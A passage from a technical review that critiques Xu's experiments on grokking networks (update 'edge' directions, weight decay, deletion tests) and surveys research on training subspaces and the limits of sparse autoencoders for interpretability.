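Xu also made synthetic pairs of directions with the same "45° subspace angle" as the strong ones, and reports p-values of at least 0.97. If p has its usual meaning here, at least 97% of the synthetic pairs overlapped at least as much as the strong directions. This would be a positive finding if the comparison is sound, since the strong directions would affect unusually distinct sets of features. The angle is puzzling, however, because three directions extracted from one window of updates are perpendicular by construction. If the synthetic pairs were only 45 degrees apart, they would naturally overlap more. Random directions in a space of 131,072 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the random-direction comparison already matches the angle and is easier to interpret.

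A low overlap means only that two weight changes affect different dictionary entries. Those entries could still describe the algorithm well, for example if they corresponded neatly to positions on each circle and v_1 and v_2 disturbed different ones. A useless SAE could also show a high overlap if it had a few constantly active entries, since these would appear on every list. Xu doesn't report how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations or what its entries respond to, and both are needed to judge how well it describes the network.

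The SAE's location also matters. Xu defines the residual stream for these tests as its state after both layers, at the position used to predict the answer. If the network works like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, it has already multiplied the waves together by then, so an SAE trained on the final state receives only the product.

### Whether the tools work at the wrong level

Xu attributes the three failures to a "category mismatch". Heads, activation features and dictionary entries all describe representations, while Xu regards a strong direction as a function over the inputs. Tools that analyze representations would then miss it however well they worked. Xu cites the sharp Fourier peak in the response to v_1 as evidence that there was something to find.

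A more modest explanation is that the tools are designed to describe a network at one moment, but Xu used them to study a change in its weights. If this is right, we can learn little from the failures about whether the tools can describe what the network learned.

Both explanations leave out the fact that Xu used the algebra of the task to group the inputs for the Fourier analysis, but not for the head, rank and SAE tests. Without the right grouping, the functional analysis also failed on the multiplication network.

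Representations show clear structure when viewed in the right coordinates. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* took a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix of a transformer trained on addition modulo 97, and found 98.5% of its energy in five frequencies (one of them zero, which is a constant). In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published set of training runs with moduli 53 and 113, plotting the embeddings one frequency at a time showed clean circles. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without any knowledge of the task, showed no circle in the same embeddings, probably because the networks used several frequencies of similar strength and the analysis returned mixtures of them.

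So whether a method found the wave depended mainly on whether it used the right coordinates, and much less on whether it examined functions or representations. Xu's own measurements also don't cleanly separate the two. The "functional" quantity f_k comes from the residual stream, and it works because it arranges the measurements by input.

Other work better supports Xu's broader point that a list of representations leaves something out. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note that researchers can compress activations into features but have no general way to compress a nonlinear map between features, such as an MLP layer. They studied the same kind of modular-addition network as Nanda and colleagues and explained its MLP as performing numerical integration (approximating an area by adding up small pieces). Knowing which waves enter and leave the layer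 was not enough to explain the layer this way. However, this gap concerns a fully trained network, and Xu's three tests didn't measure it.

### Fairer tests

All three tests lack a positive control, a weight change whose meaning is known in advance. One could, for instance, find a small change to the attention weights that strengthens a single wave in the trained network and run the same three measurements on it. If head purity, effective rank and SAE overlap also showed nothing for this change, they would be too insensitive to support any conclusion about the strong directions.

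For head attribution, the obvious experiment is to apply the shift along v_k to one head at a time and calculate the response over all 9,409 pairs. A few heads might produce the whole wave even if every head moved. To find out which heads mattered for learning, one could reset one head's weights to their values from 500 steps earlier, leave the other heads unchanged, and measure how much test accuracy falls.

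A fair test of probing would train probes for a specific quantity. In the addition network, that could be the cosine and sine of the sum at frequency 26, with some unused frequencies as controls, using linear probes trained on each saved copy. If the probes for frequency 26 improved while v_1 pointed along a wave of that frequency, probing would have tracked the change. Running the probes before and after a shift along v_k would more directly test the link between that direction and the probed quantity.

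The SAE needs a test of what its entries mean. Because the table of inputs is complete, the test can record each entry's activity on all the pairs and take its Fourier transform. A sharp peak at one of the network's frequencies would show that the SAE had captured part of the algorithm. The test should also cover an SAE trained on the MLP's neurons, where the waves combine, and check that the network still answers correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

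These versions of the tests use the known algebra, as the Fourier analysis did. They would show whether the tools can detect the structure. A separate comparison could then withhold the algebra from every method to see which can discover it.

### The time of measurement

A network that has just reached high test accuracy may still be changing internally. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, using the same formula as Xu. In the MLPs that grokked addition modulo 59 fastest, it fell from about 50 when test accuracy passed 90% to about 7 after 200,000 steps. Across the settings in which the networks learned the task and compressed, the effective rank at grokking was usually three to five times its final value. For a one-layer transformer, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

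On addition, the embedding took about 18,000 more steps after grokking to settle near its final rank, roughly as long as the network had needed to grok. Truong also found that layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, affected the timing. In a transformer without it, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking, compared with 25% when Truong added it and changed nothing else. This comparison used few seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain. Truong had proposed in advance that layer normalization had this effect because it made the network insensitive to the scale of the input, but a control experiment ruled that out.

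Xu's networks use layer normalization, and Xu didn't train them for long after they generalised. In the later analysis of the same design, the copy of the addition network that Xu labels "post-grok" comes from step 3,975, roughly 1,000 steps after the typical run reached 90% accuracy. If the embeddings behave as Truong's did, much of their compression was still to come, and an SAE trained at that point would have learned a dictionary for a temporary state. The effective rank of 40 might also differ in a settled network, but Truong's correction doesn't apply to it, because Truong measured the embedding matrix and Xu measured the response to a weight shift.

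Waiting longer also has a drawback, because the update directions lose influence. Xu measured how much shifts along these directions changed the network's local input-output behaviour, compared with random shifts. In three addition runs, the ratio peaked at 8 to 12 before grokking and then fell to between 1 and 5. For a² + b² it ended at 1.13. Directions that Xu extracted from the gradients, before the optimizer had processed them, showed no such fall. The SAE test took place after grokking, when the strong update directions were least distinctive, so its failure to distinguish them from random directions is less surprising than it would have been earlier.

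The type of probe can matter as much as when in training it is used. In the bracket-tracking networks, Xu trained linear probes to read the nesting depth. They explained 98% of its variation at grokking but only 86% later in training, when a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units still explained 99%. The linear probe's score fell because the network had changed how it stored the depth, not because it had lost the information. When Xu continued training without weight decay, the linear probe recovered to 99%, and when the decay was doubled it fell to 71%. Test accuracy stayed above 97% in both cases.

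Repeating each test throughout training would remove the need to choose one moment. It would require a new set of random directions at each stage, and either a new SAE for each stage or a single SAE trained on activations from all of them.

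## Whether these directions drive learning

Xu's original paper calls the strong update directions "functional subspaces governing learning", but it contains no experiment that blocks or removes them. In Xu's later experiments, blocking the directions while a network learned addition barely changed how long it took. Confining the attention weights to three random directions at each step worked at least as well as confining them to the strong ones. But in networks that had finished learning other tasks, deleting the strong directions from the weights severely reduced their accuracy.

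### What goes into an update

The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimizer moves the weights a short step against the gradient, so its updates and the gradient lie along the same line. AdamW does more. It keeps two running averages for each weight, m and s. For a weight θ with gradient g, and with Xu's settings, one step is (leaving out some small corrections):

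m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

s ← 0.98s + 0.02g²

θ ← θ − 0.001 (m/√s + θ)

The average m is the momentum, which mixes in gradients from roughly the last ten steps. Dividing by √s rescales the step. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, the gradient points almost entirely along the first weight, but m/√s is 1 for both, so AdamW moves them equally. The final θ in the last line is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, or about 2.5% between copies saved 25 steps apart, whether or not this helps with the task.

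In a network that learns several tasks at once, the gradient is also a sum. If one task has the gradient (1, 3) and another has (1, −3), the sum is (2, 0), so the second weight doesn't move even though both tasks are more sensitive to it than to the first.

Xu lists these four effects as reasons the main directions of the updates may be a poor guide to what the network is learning, but doesn't measure them separately. Momentum probably matters least, because it averages over fewer training steps than there are between saved copies.

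### Gradient directions against update directions

Xu then repeated the extraction with gradients in place of updates. For each saved copy of the network, Xu computed the gradient on the same 512 input pairs, then took the main directions of 20 successive gradients. To compare these with the update directions, Xu shifted the attention weights slightly along each direction and measured how far the network's centroids moved. Centroids are vectors that summarise how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. The coupling of a direction is the average squared movement divided by the median for 20 random directions, so a direction with a coupling of 1 moves the centroids only as much as a typical random direction does.

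The table gives the peak coupling for each single-task network, averaged over its three leading directions, and the range for a network that learned all four operations together:

| Operation | Update directions | Gradient directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9.0 | 220 |
| a − b | 3.5 | 191 |
| a × b | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |
| All four in one network | 0.1 to 0.9 | 20 to 45 |

For the single-task networks, the update figures come from one seed and the gradient figures are averages over three. Results vary a lot between seeds (multiplication peaked at 327, 101 and 217), but even the lowest gradient figure is more than ten times the highest update figure. The coupling uses squared lengths, so a value of 220 means the centroids moved about 15 times as far as they did for a random shift, and a value of 9 means 3 times as far.

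The high single-task figures follow almost automatically from how the gradient and the centroids are defined. The gradient is the direction in which a small shift changes the error fastest. The error depends on the network's logits, and the centroids are derivatives of those same logits, so by the chain rule a shift along the gradient has to move the centroids a great deal. Xu acknowledges this, calling the result "near-tautologically large". Combining gradients over time weakened the coupling, which supports this explanation. The coupling was 648 for a single gradient, 212 for a window of 20 and 140 for a window of 40. Xu concludes that the window isn't what makes the directions special in single-task training.

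Xu considers the multitask network's result more important. The network learned all four operations to at least 99% accuracy, but shifts along its main update directions moved the centroids less than random shifts did. Gradients computed for one task at a time recovered a strong coupling, although for multiplication it reached only 12 to 22. This comparison replaces both updates with gradients and the sum of the tasks with separate tasks. Gradients of the summed error would show how much of the failure comes from the summing and how much from AdamW. The chain-rule argument also applies here, because each task's gradient and centroids come from the same logits. The multitask figures are therefore better evidence that update directions can miss what a network is learning than that gradient directions capture it.

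The gradient directions aren't unique either. In another analysis, Xu computed a separate gradient for each of 512 examples at a single point in training and took the three directions along which these gradients varied most. All three had strong coupling, but the first was nearly perpendicular to the average gradient for much of training. At least four directions are therefore strong candidates for driving learning at any one time, and the method determines which of them an analysis finds.

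Xu now thinks the gradient, rather than the optimizer's update, is the right thing to analyse. The tests of head purity, effective rank and sparse autoencoder features all used update directions, which Xu now considers a contaminated version of the directions that matter. Xu doesn't repeat the tests on gradient directions.

### Blocking the directions during training

A shift along a strongly coupled direction would change the network a lot, but the network may not need to move that way to learn. To test whether it does, Xu trained addition networks from three seeds under five conditions. One was normal training, and in the other four Xu either removed the part of each attention gradient that lay along three directions or kept only that part. The three directions were either the current edge directions (here taken from gradients) or random ones redrawn at every step. The embeddings, MLPs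 and output weights trained normally in all five conditions.

Xu also ran a version that filtered the finished AdamW update, for both addition and multiplication. The table shows the average number of steps until test accuracy reached 98%:

| Condition | Addition, gradient filtered | Addition, update filtered | Multiplication, update filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3,358 | 3,342 | 3,208 |
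| Edge directions removed | 3,300 | 2,758 | 2,942 |
| Random directions removed | 3,358 | 3,417 | 3,208 |
| Only edge directions kept | 1,525 | 1,683 | 1,692 |
| Only random directions kept | 1,425 | 1,467 | 1,567 |

Filtering the gradient is cleaner than filtering the update, because AdamW then never receives the blocked part. When Xu filtered the update, AdamW's running averages still contained information from the full gradient. Xu blames this for the apparent speed-up from removing the edge directions. The speed-up was 21% on addition and vanished when Xu filtered the gradient instead. Filtering the update also removes weight decay along those directions, which could have contributed to the speed-up.

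Filtering the edge directions out of the gradient made grokking happen 25, 100 and 50 steps earlier in the three seeds. Normal training varied by more than 500 steps from seed to seed, so this is no real effect. Keeping only the edge directions more than halved the time to grokking, but so did keeping only random ones. Xu describes the two as statistically indistinguishable. If anything, the random directions did slightly better, since they were faster in eight of the nine matched pairs of runs and tied in the ninth.

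This rules out the plainest meaning of "drive". If movement of the attention weights along the edge directions drove the learning of addition, blocking it should have delayed grokking, and random directions should have been a poor substitute. Neither happened. The directions may well drive learning in a weaker sense, where the network learns through changes along them in a normal run and finds another route only when they are blocked. They would then be a record of what happened without being necessary for it. Xu similarly calls them diagnostic of where features form but not uniquely causal.

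### Why three random directions are enough

Xu attributes the speed-up to the number of directions, arguing that most of the normal movement of the attention weights is redundant and that limiting each step to three directions removes this redundancy.

Xu doesn't consider a simpler explanation, which is that the attention weights in the random condition may have barely moved from their starting values over the 1,467 steps. Projecting a vector onto three random directions in a space of 131,072 dimensions keeps, on average, 3/131,072 of its squared length, or about 0.5% of its length. The filtered updates would therefore have moved the attention weights about 0.5% as far as usual at each step, unless Xu rescaled the steps afterwards, which the paper doesn't mention. Because Xu drew new random directions each time, these small movements also wouldn't have added up in a useful direction.

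When Xu filtered the gradient, AdamW's rescaling would have restored most of the step's size but not its direction, so the attention weights received nearly random steps plus the usual weight decay. In both versions, their updates carried almost no information about the error. The result may therefore have little to do with the number three, and the network may simply learn modular addition faster when its attention weights don't learn.

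The condition that keeps only the edge directions is harder to interpret this way because it may preserve far more of the gradient, and Xu doesn't report how much. Runs with the attention weights frozen, or with 30 or 300 random directions, would test the idea directly. If grokking slowed as the number of random directions rose, the attention weights' own learning would be the likely cause of the delay.

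Some other work suggests the same conclusion. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with attention fixed at equal weights on a, b and the equals sign. The networks could no longer learn which positions to attend to, although the rest of each attention head still trained. Test accuracy rose without the usual delay and peaked at 100% with every seed. Equal attention suits addition because a + b doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so a plain average of the two embeddings contains all the information the later layers use to compute the sum.

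*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) used a two-layer transformer of almost the same design as Xu's, also on addition modulo 97. It held the query and key matrices, which determine where a head looks, at a fixed size, so weight decay could not shrink them, but they could still rotate. With the optimizer settings that gave the best results, the normal network grokked in all five runs and the constrained one in only two of five. A version with these matrices frozen grokked in one of two identical runs, after 12,600 passes through the data, compared with 3,700 and 4,400 for the normal network.

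The paper concludes that changes in the size of the embedding, MLP and output weights cause grokking, and that the query and key matrices have no causal role. The comparison of five runs against two doesn't support a claim that strong, and training accuracy collapsed repeatedly in every version. The two papers could still be compatible. Fixing the size of the query and key matrices stops weight decay from shrinking them towards zero, where attention becomes uniform, as in Yildirim's networks.

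Xu calculates the edge from the attention weights alone, so it is an unlikely place to find the source of learning if attention has little to learn in this task. Nanda and colleagues also attribute much of the finished network's computation to the embeddings and the MLP. Those parts were free to learn in every condition of Xu's experiment, so it doesn't show whether main directions calculated from all the weights would be necessary.

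Weight decay did matter. When Xu switched it off for one seed, neither the normal network nor the two that kept only three directions grokked within 8,000 steps. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, independently found the same pattern across 210 runs on addition modulo 97. Networks rarely grokked when weight decay was below about 0.016 and almost always grokked once it reached 0.1. Between 0.1 and 2, they grokked faster as weight decay increased. At 10, training failed and all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns.

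### From gradient to weight decay

Weight decay also contributes to the edge itself. Xu studied this in the networks that track brackets (the Dyck task) and those that translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions (the SCAN task). The SCAN network is the larger, with about 1.5 million weights. Each AdamW update is the sum of a gradient part and a weight-decay part, so Xu could separate the two exactly and calculate how much each contributed along v_1.

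In both tasks, movement along v_1 switched at grokking from being driven mostly by the gradient to almost entirely by weight decay. At that point, the gradient and weight decay also pushed the weights in the same direction along v_1, but opposed each other along weaker directions. Xu considers this alignment the signature of the transition and notes that it never appeared in runs without weight decay, which also never grokked. But those runs couldn't have shown it, because they had no weight decay for the gradient to align with.

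Xu describes a lifecycle in which the edge first learns and then compresses. The later figures fit this for SCAN, where the gradient's share was still only 2% late in training. In Dyck, it had returned to 87%. The change at grokking was therefore lasting in one task and temporary in the other, and Xu sorts the tasks into three classes of edge:

| Class | Task | Gradient's share late in training | Rotation of v_1 | Functional content (R²) |
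|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Modular arithmetic | "High" | "Moderate" | "High" |
| Mixed | Dyck | 87% | 18° | 0.80 |
| Compression | SCAN | 2% | 8° | 0.04 |

The last column is Xu's measure of how much task-related content the direction carries, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In SCAN, the strongest direction of weight change carried almost none. It was mainly the direction in which the weights were shrinking.

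Xu attributes the differences to spare capacity. A network with many more weights than its task requires can shrink in ways that don't affect its answers, so weight decay dominates the edge. This is still a hypothesis, because there are only three classes with one task in each, and the table has no figures for modular arithmetic. It leads to the testable prediction that large language models will mostly fall into the compression class. If so, looking for functional modes in a language model's main update directions would turn up little except shrinkage, and a sparse autoencoder's failure to detect those directions would not matter.

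The SCAN results also show that the size of a movement is a poor guide to its importance. By the time weight decay dominates, the network has already generalised. When Xu continued training a grokked Dyck network without weight decay, the length of its weight vector ended up at 40, compared with 15 with weight decay, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### Deleting the edge from a trained network

Xu found that, after grokking, deleting the top two directions from the attention weights lowered the Dyck network's accuracy by 0.58 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the SCAN network's by 0.49. Deleting a random plane changed accuracy by less than 0.0001 in each of 20 trials. But small shifts along v_1 had almost no effect on the network's output, which seems to conflict with the deletion results.

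Xu's explanation is that the network depends on the orientation of v_1 but not on the weights' position along it. The large spectral gap keeps the orientation stable. The error is nearly flat along v_1, so weight decay can move the weights in that direction without doing harm.

It is hard to see how this could work. The direction v_1 summarises recent updates, and a trained network has no access to its own history. Its output depends only on its current weights. Deleting v_1 and v_2 means calculating

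θ′ = θ − (v_1·θ)v_1 − (v_2·θ)v_2

where θ is the list of attention weights. This moves the weights by a distance that depends on how much of θ lies along the two directions. It doesn't alter the orientation of anything.

A simpler explanation is that the deletion removes a large part of the weights. A direction made up entirely of weight decay is −θ scaled to length one. A small shift along it multiplies every attention weight by something like 0.995, which would hardly affect the network, but deleting it sets every attention weight to zero, which switches attention off. Real edges are only partly weight decay, but the same reasoning applies to any direction that contains a large share of θ.

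The random planes do not control for this effect. The attention weights of a two-layer transformer of this width have 131,072 dimensions, and a random plane contains only about 0.4% of a vector's length, so deleting that plane barely changes the weights. Two deletions that remove the same number of dimensions can differ a hundredfold in how far they move the weights. Matching the number of dimensions therefore does not establish Xu's claim that the difference is "not a norm effect".

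The distance a deletion moves the weights matters because, near a minimum, the error rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance. Xu measured a curvature of 0.078 along v_1 in the Dyck network. At that curvature, a shift of 0.05 would raise the error by 0.0001, while a shift of 5 would raise it by about 1, if the formula held that far. The whole network's weight vector had a length of about 15, so a deletion could plausibly move the weights by several units. Xu also found that the error was nearly flat along all the directions tested in the grokked network, so flatness wasn't specific to the edge.

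Some of the evidence favours this explanation. Deleting the edge worsened performance by only 0.03 in a SCAN network that had merely memorised its data. That network was trained without weight decay, so there was no particular reason for its edge to point along its weights. The Dyck result is less clear, because the gradient again supplied most of the movement along v_1 late in training. But a steady gradient can also build up a large component of the weights along v_1. In that case, deleting the edge would undo part of what the network had learned, and the edge would matter for that reason rather than just for its share of the total length.

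Xu's paper omits two checks that would distinguish these possibilities. Xu could report the share of θ that lies along v_1 and v_2, which takes one line of code. Xu could also move the weights by the same distance in random directions, or shrink them all by the same proportion, and compare the damage.

Such controls are practical, as a different experiment on grokked transformers shows. Verma reset some attention heads to new random weights and found that the heads then diversified less in later training. Clipping the weights to a matching size without resetting them had no such effect, so weight size alone was not the cause. Verma works independently of Xu and discusses Xu's papers, but measures attention patterns and doesn't calculate the edge. No independent researcher appears to have repeated Xu's edge measurements or the two removal experiments.

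### The earlier debate about small subspaces

Xu's experiments belong to an older argument about whether the largest part of a training step is the useful part. That argument began with *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), in which Gur-Ari and colleagues studied the directions along which the error curves most sharply. These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and a classifier typically has about as many of them as it has classes. After a short period of training, the gradient lay almost entirely within this small set of directions, which changed only slowly. Gur-Ari's team suggested that learning might happen mostly there.

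Song and colleagues tested that suggestion in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* by filtering the training steps, much as Xu did later. They trained image and text classifiers until the gradient aligned with the sharply curved directions, then restricted every step to those directions, and the error stopped falling. When they instead removed those directions from every step, training went on as well as before, even though this discarded most of the gradient.

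Song and colleagues explain this by comparing the error to a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. For example, if the error is ½(1000x² + y²), then near the floor, at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely across the valley. But the x term contributes only 0.05 to the error, while the y term contributes 0.125, so most of the remaining improvement comes from moving along the floor. Random variation between batches of data keeps pushing the weights up the walls, which produces a large gradient with little lasting effect. When they computed the gradient on all the data at once and took small steps, the gradient no longer aligned with the steep directions.

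Several later papers found the same split. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) confirmed that training works without the steep directions, but found that it often becomes unstable when the steps are large. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the steep part of each step mainly affected stability, while scaling the rest changed the speed of learning. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extended the finding to training in which several machines work separately and periodically average their weights. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derived a limit on the step size for each part. A step along the steep directions lowers the expected error only if it is short enough, so a direction can make up most of the gradient without helping to reduce the error.

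The outcome depends on how one chooses the directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted them by how a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights. Most directions belonged to a "bulk", along which the change reached the final weights almost unaltered. Training restricted to about 1,000 of these bulk directions failed, while training restricted to a similar number of the others worked nearly as well as unrestricted training. In Song and colleagues' experiments the bulk drove learning, but they use the word for a different set of directions.

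Xu's edge is a third choice, based on movement rather than curvature. In the grokked Dyck network, the edge was flat, whereas Song and colleagues blocked steep directions, so their result doesn't carry over directly. AdamW complicates the comparison further, because Song and colleagues found that Adam, on which AdamW is based, greatly enlarges the part of the step outside the steep directions. Their method does carry over, because they had to block the dominant directions to discover that training could do without them.

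### Random directions in larger models

Research on saving memory in language-model training offers another comparison for Xu's random directions. One method, GaLore, reduces each weight matrix's gradient to its strongest directions, often 128 of them, and recalculates these at intervals. Researchers disagree about whether these directions work better than random ones. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) found that they did on a classification task. *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) argues that random directions can match or outperform chosen ones, because the quality of the approximation hardly changes as the chosen directions rotate.

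*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. Thomas split a batch of text in half and calculated the top 128 directions from each half, at the same training step of a language model with 160 million weights. Only about 39 of the 128 were reproducible, and the rest changed with the sample. Directions from the two halves differed about as much as directions calculated many training steps apart, so most of their apparent movement during training was sampling noise. On this account, careful selection helps only with the reproducible directions.

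But this can't explain Xu's result. GaLore's directions retained around 70% of the squared gradient in Thomas's measurements, and Thomas expects other choices to do about as well only if they include the few strongest directions. Xu's three random directions retained about 0.002%. A language model that received so little of its gradient would probably learn very slowly, if at all. This is another reason to suspect that Xu's networks learned mainly through the weights Xu left alone.

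Thomas's split-batch test would be a useful check on the edge itself. Xu calculates gradients on a single batch of 512 pairs and hasn't measured how much the directions change with a different batch. If two halves of the same data gave different v_1, v_2 and v_3, their exact orientation would mean little, and there would be no reason to expect an interpretability tool to recover it.

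## Sparse autoencoders: reconstructing activations or recovering computation

Researchers mainly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe trained networks. Xu's overlap test on the edge directions does not settle whether an SAE's dictionary entries match the quantities the network uses in its computation. Several groups have tested this, mostly on language models, and found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering those quantities, and that a dictionary trained on a component's input-output mapping can come closer to doing so.

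### What the objective leaves open

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately using few active dictionary entries. Dictionaries that are equally accurate and equally sparse get the same score, even if the network uses only one of them.

People who expect sparse autoencoders to find the right dictionary anyway usually rely on the strong feature hypothesis. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines this as the claim that a feature is a direction in activation space with a specific function in the network, and that such directions are enough to break down any mechanism usefully.

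Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, use four examples to argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model".

In the simplest example, a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but it treats them as unrelated. The activations still trace out the curve because they are a transformation of the inputs. An SAE would use its dictionary entries to describe this curve, even though the network doesn't use it in its calculation.

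An SAE's entries can also differ in resolution from the directions that later layers read. For example, an SAE with 500 entries could cover a curve with 500 short segments, while the later layers read only 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely at a few important places. Both sets describe the same activations, but most of their entries don't match.

In the third example, a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries can use one for each combination, with one active at a time. It can also use one each for red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time. Sparsity favours the combinations, which the network doesn't use. The preference can reverse if three colours and three shapes are active at once in every combination, because the combined code would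 then need nine active entries and the separate code six. In either case, the sparser code isn't necessarily the one the later layers read.

In the last example, ten neurons approximate x² when the next layer adds up their activations a with suitable weights w. Only the sum w·a affects the rest of the network, so one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters and the other nine are by-products of the approximation. An SAE trained on a would probably not recover w. A realistic layer might pack 80,000 such calculations into 40,000 neurons, and their by-products would then overlap.

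One commenter objected that the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons immediately recovers w. This is true, but a gradient contains information about the later layers, so the objection supports the claim that activations alone are not enough. Others suggested changing a candidate feature and watching the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this gives some evidence, but a direction that is only close to the one the network uses could pass the same test.

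A third objection is that people value SAEs for producing readable concepts, and that if an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", one can add their effects to get the effect of red. Chughtai and Bushnaq reply that the raw neurons also contain all the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right combinations. The objection seems right when someone only wants to know whether a network represents a concept, but it is weaker when they want to know how the network calculates, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

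They concede that their argument isn't decisive. They also agree with a commenter that transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input, share some of the problems. If a layer only rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments and learn to rotate each one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If much of the structure in activations comes from the data, an SAE should find readable features even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on activations from the trained models, from the same models before training, and from versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.

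A language model described what activates an entry of the SAE, and the SAE's score measured how well that description predicted which words would activate the entry. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

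Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums x = Dz, where z lists the few items present and D holds their directions. After a layer multiplies by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

If a layer's input is Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a sparse list, a linear layer W outputs WDz, which is the same sparse list with a new dictionary WD. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations the outputs of random MLPs also looked sparse. Language is itself sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence. In the random versions of the largest model, Heap and colleagues found entries that responded to single words such as "trainers", "small" and "tasks".

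A random network does pass on the identity of its input words, and those entries correctly describe that. A high score is therefore not evidence that training created the feature. The number of distinct words that activated an entry did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models this number increased with depth, and some entries responded consistently to many different words. In random models the entries responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

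The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are. Modular addition may be more like chess, because the network has to learn a circular structure that its inputs lack.

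### Dictionaries that have learned very little

Another check is to randomise the SAE and leave the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this after first testing SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions. Four types of SAE were trained on these vectors, each with exactly 3,200 entries and 20 active at a time.

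When all the items were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the items. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits active entries across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, found 3 of the 3,200. When some items were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the items, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

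The researchers then trained SAEs on language models while restricting what the SAEs could learn. They fixed the dictionary directions at random values, fixed the encoder (which decides when entries are active) at random values, or kept each direction close to its random start. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
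|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Identifying a concept from five entries | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In a single run, descriptions of the entries scored 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions "match" normal SAEs, which overstates their results. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the normal SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. In 21 of the 30 it was significantly better at identifying concepts from one entry, and in 20 it was significantly better at editing. Guessing scores 0.50 on the concept task, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.66 is more than a quarter of the normal SAE's margin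 over chance.

The version kept near random still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its start. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the concept score only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

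The editing scores from the other layer of Gemma and from Llama are hard to use because they all lie between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5.

The experiment still shows that a good score needs to be compared with a baseline. An SAE with 73,728 entries will contain some that correlate with almost any concept, whether or not it learned that concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The earlier tests on modular arithmetic have a similar gap, because Xu compared against random weight directions but not a random dictionary.

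### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If activations had one correct dictionary and training found it, two SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights would learn the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the entries of two SAEs as closely as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

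By this count, two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had good descriptions, so any single training run misses some interpretable features.

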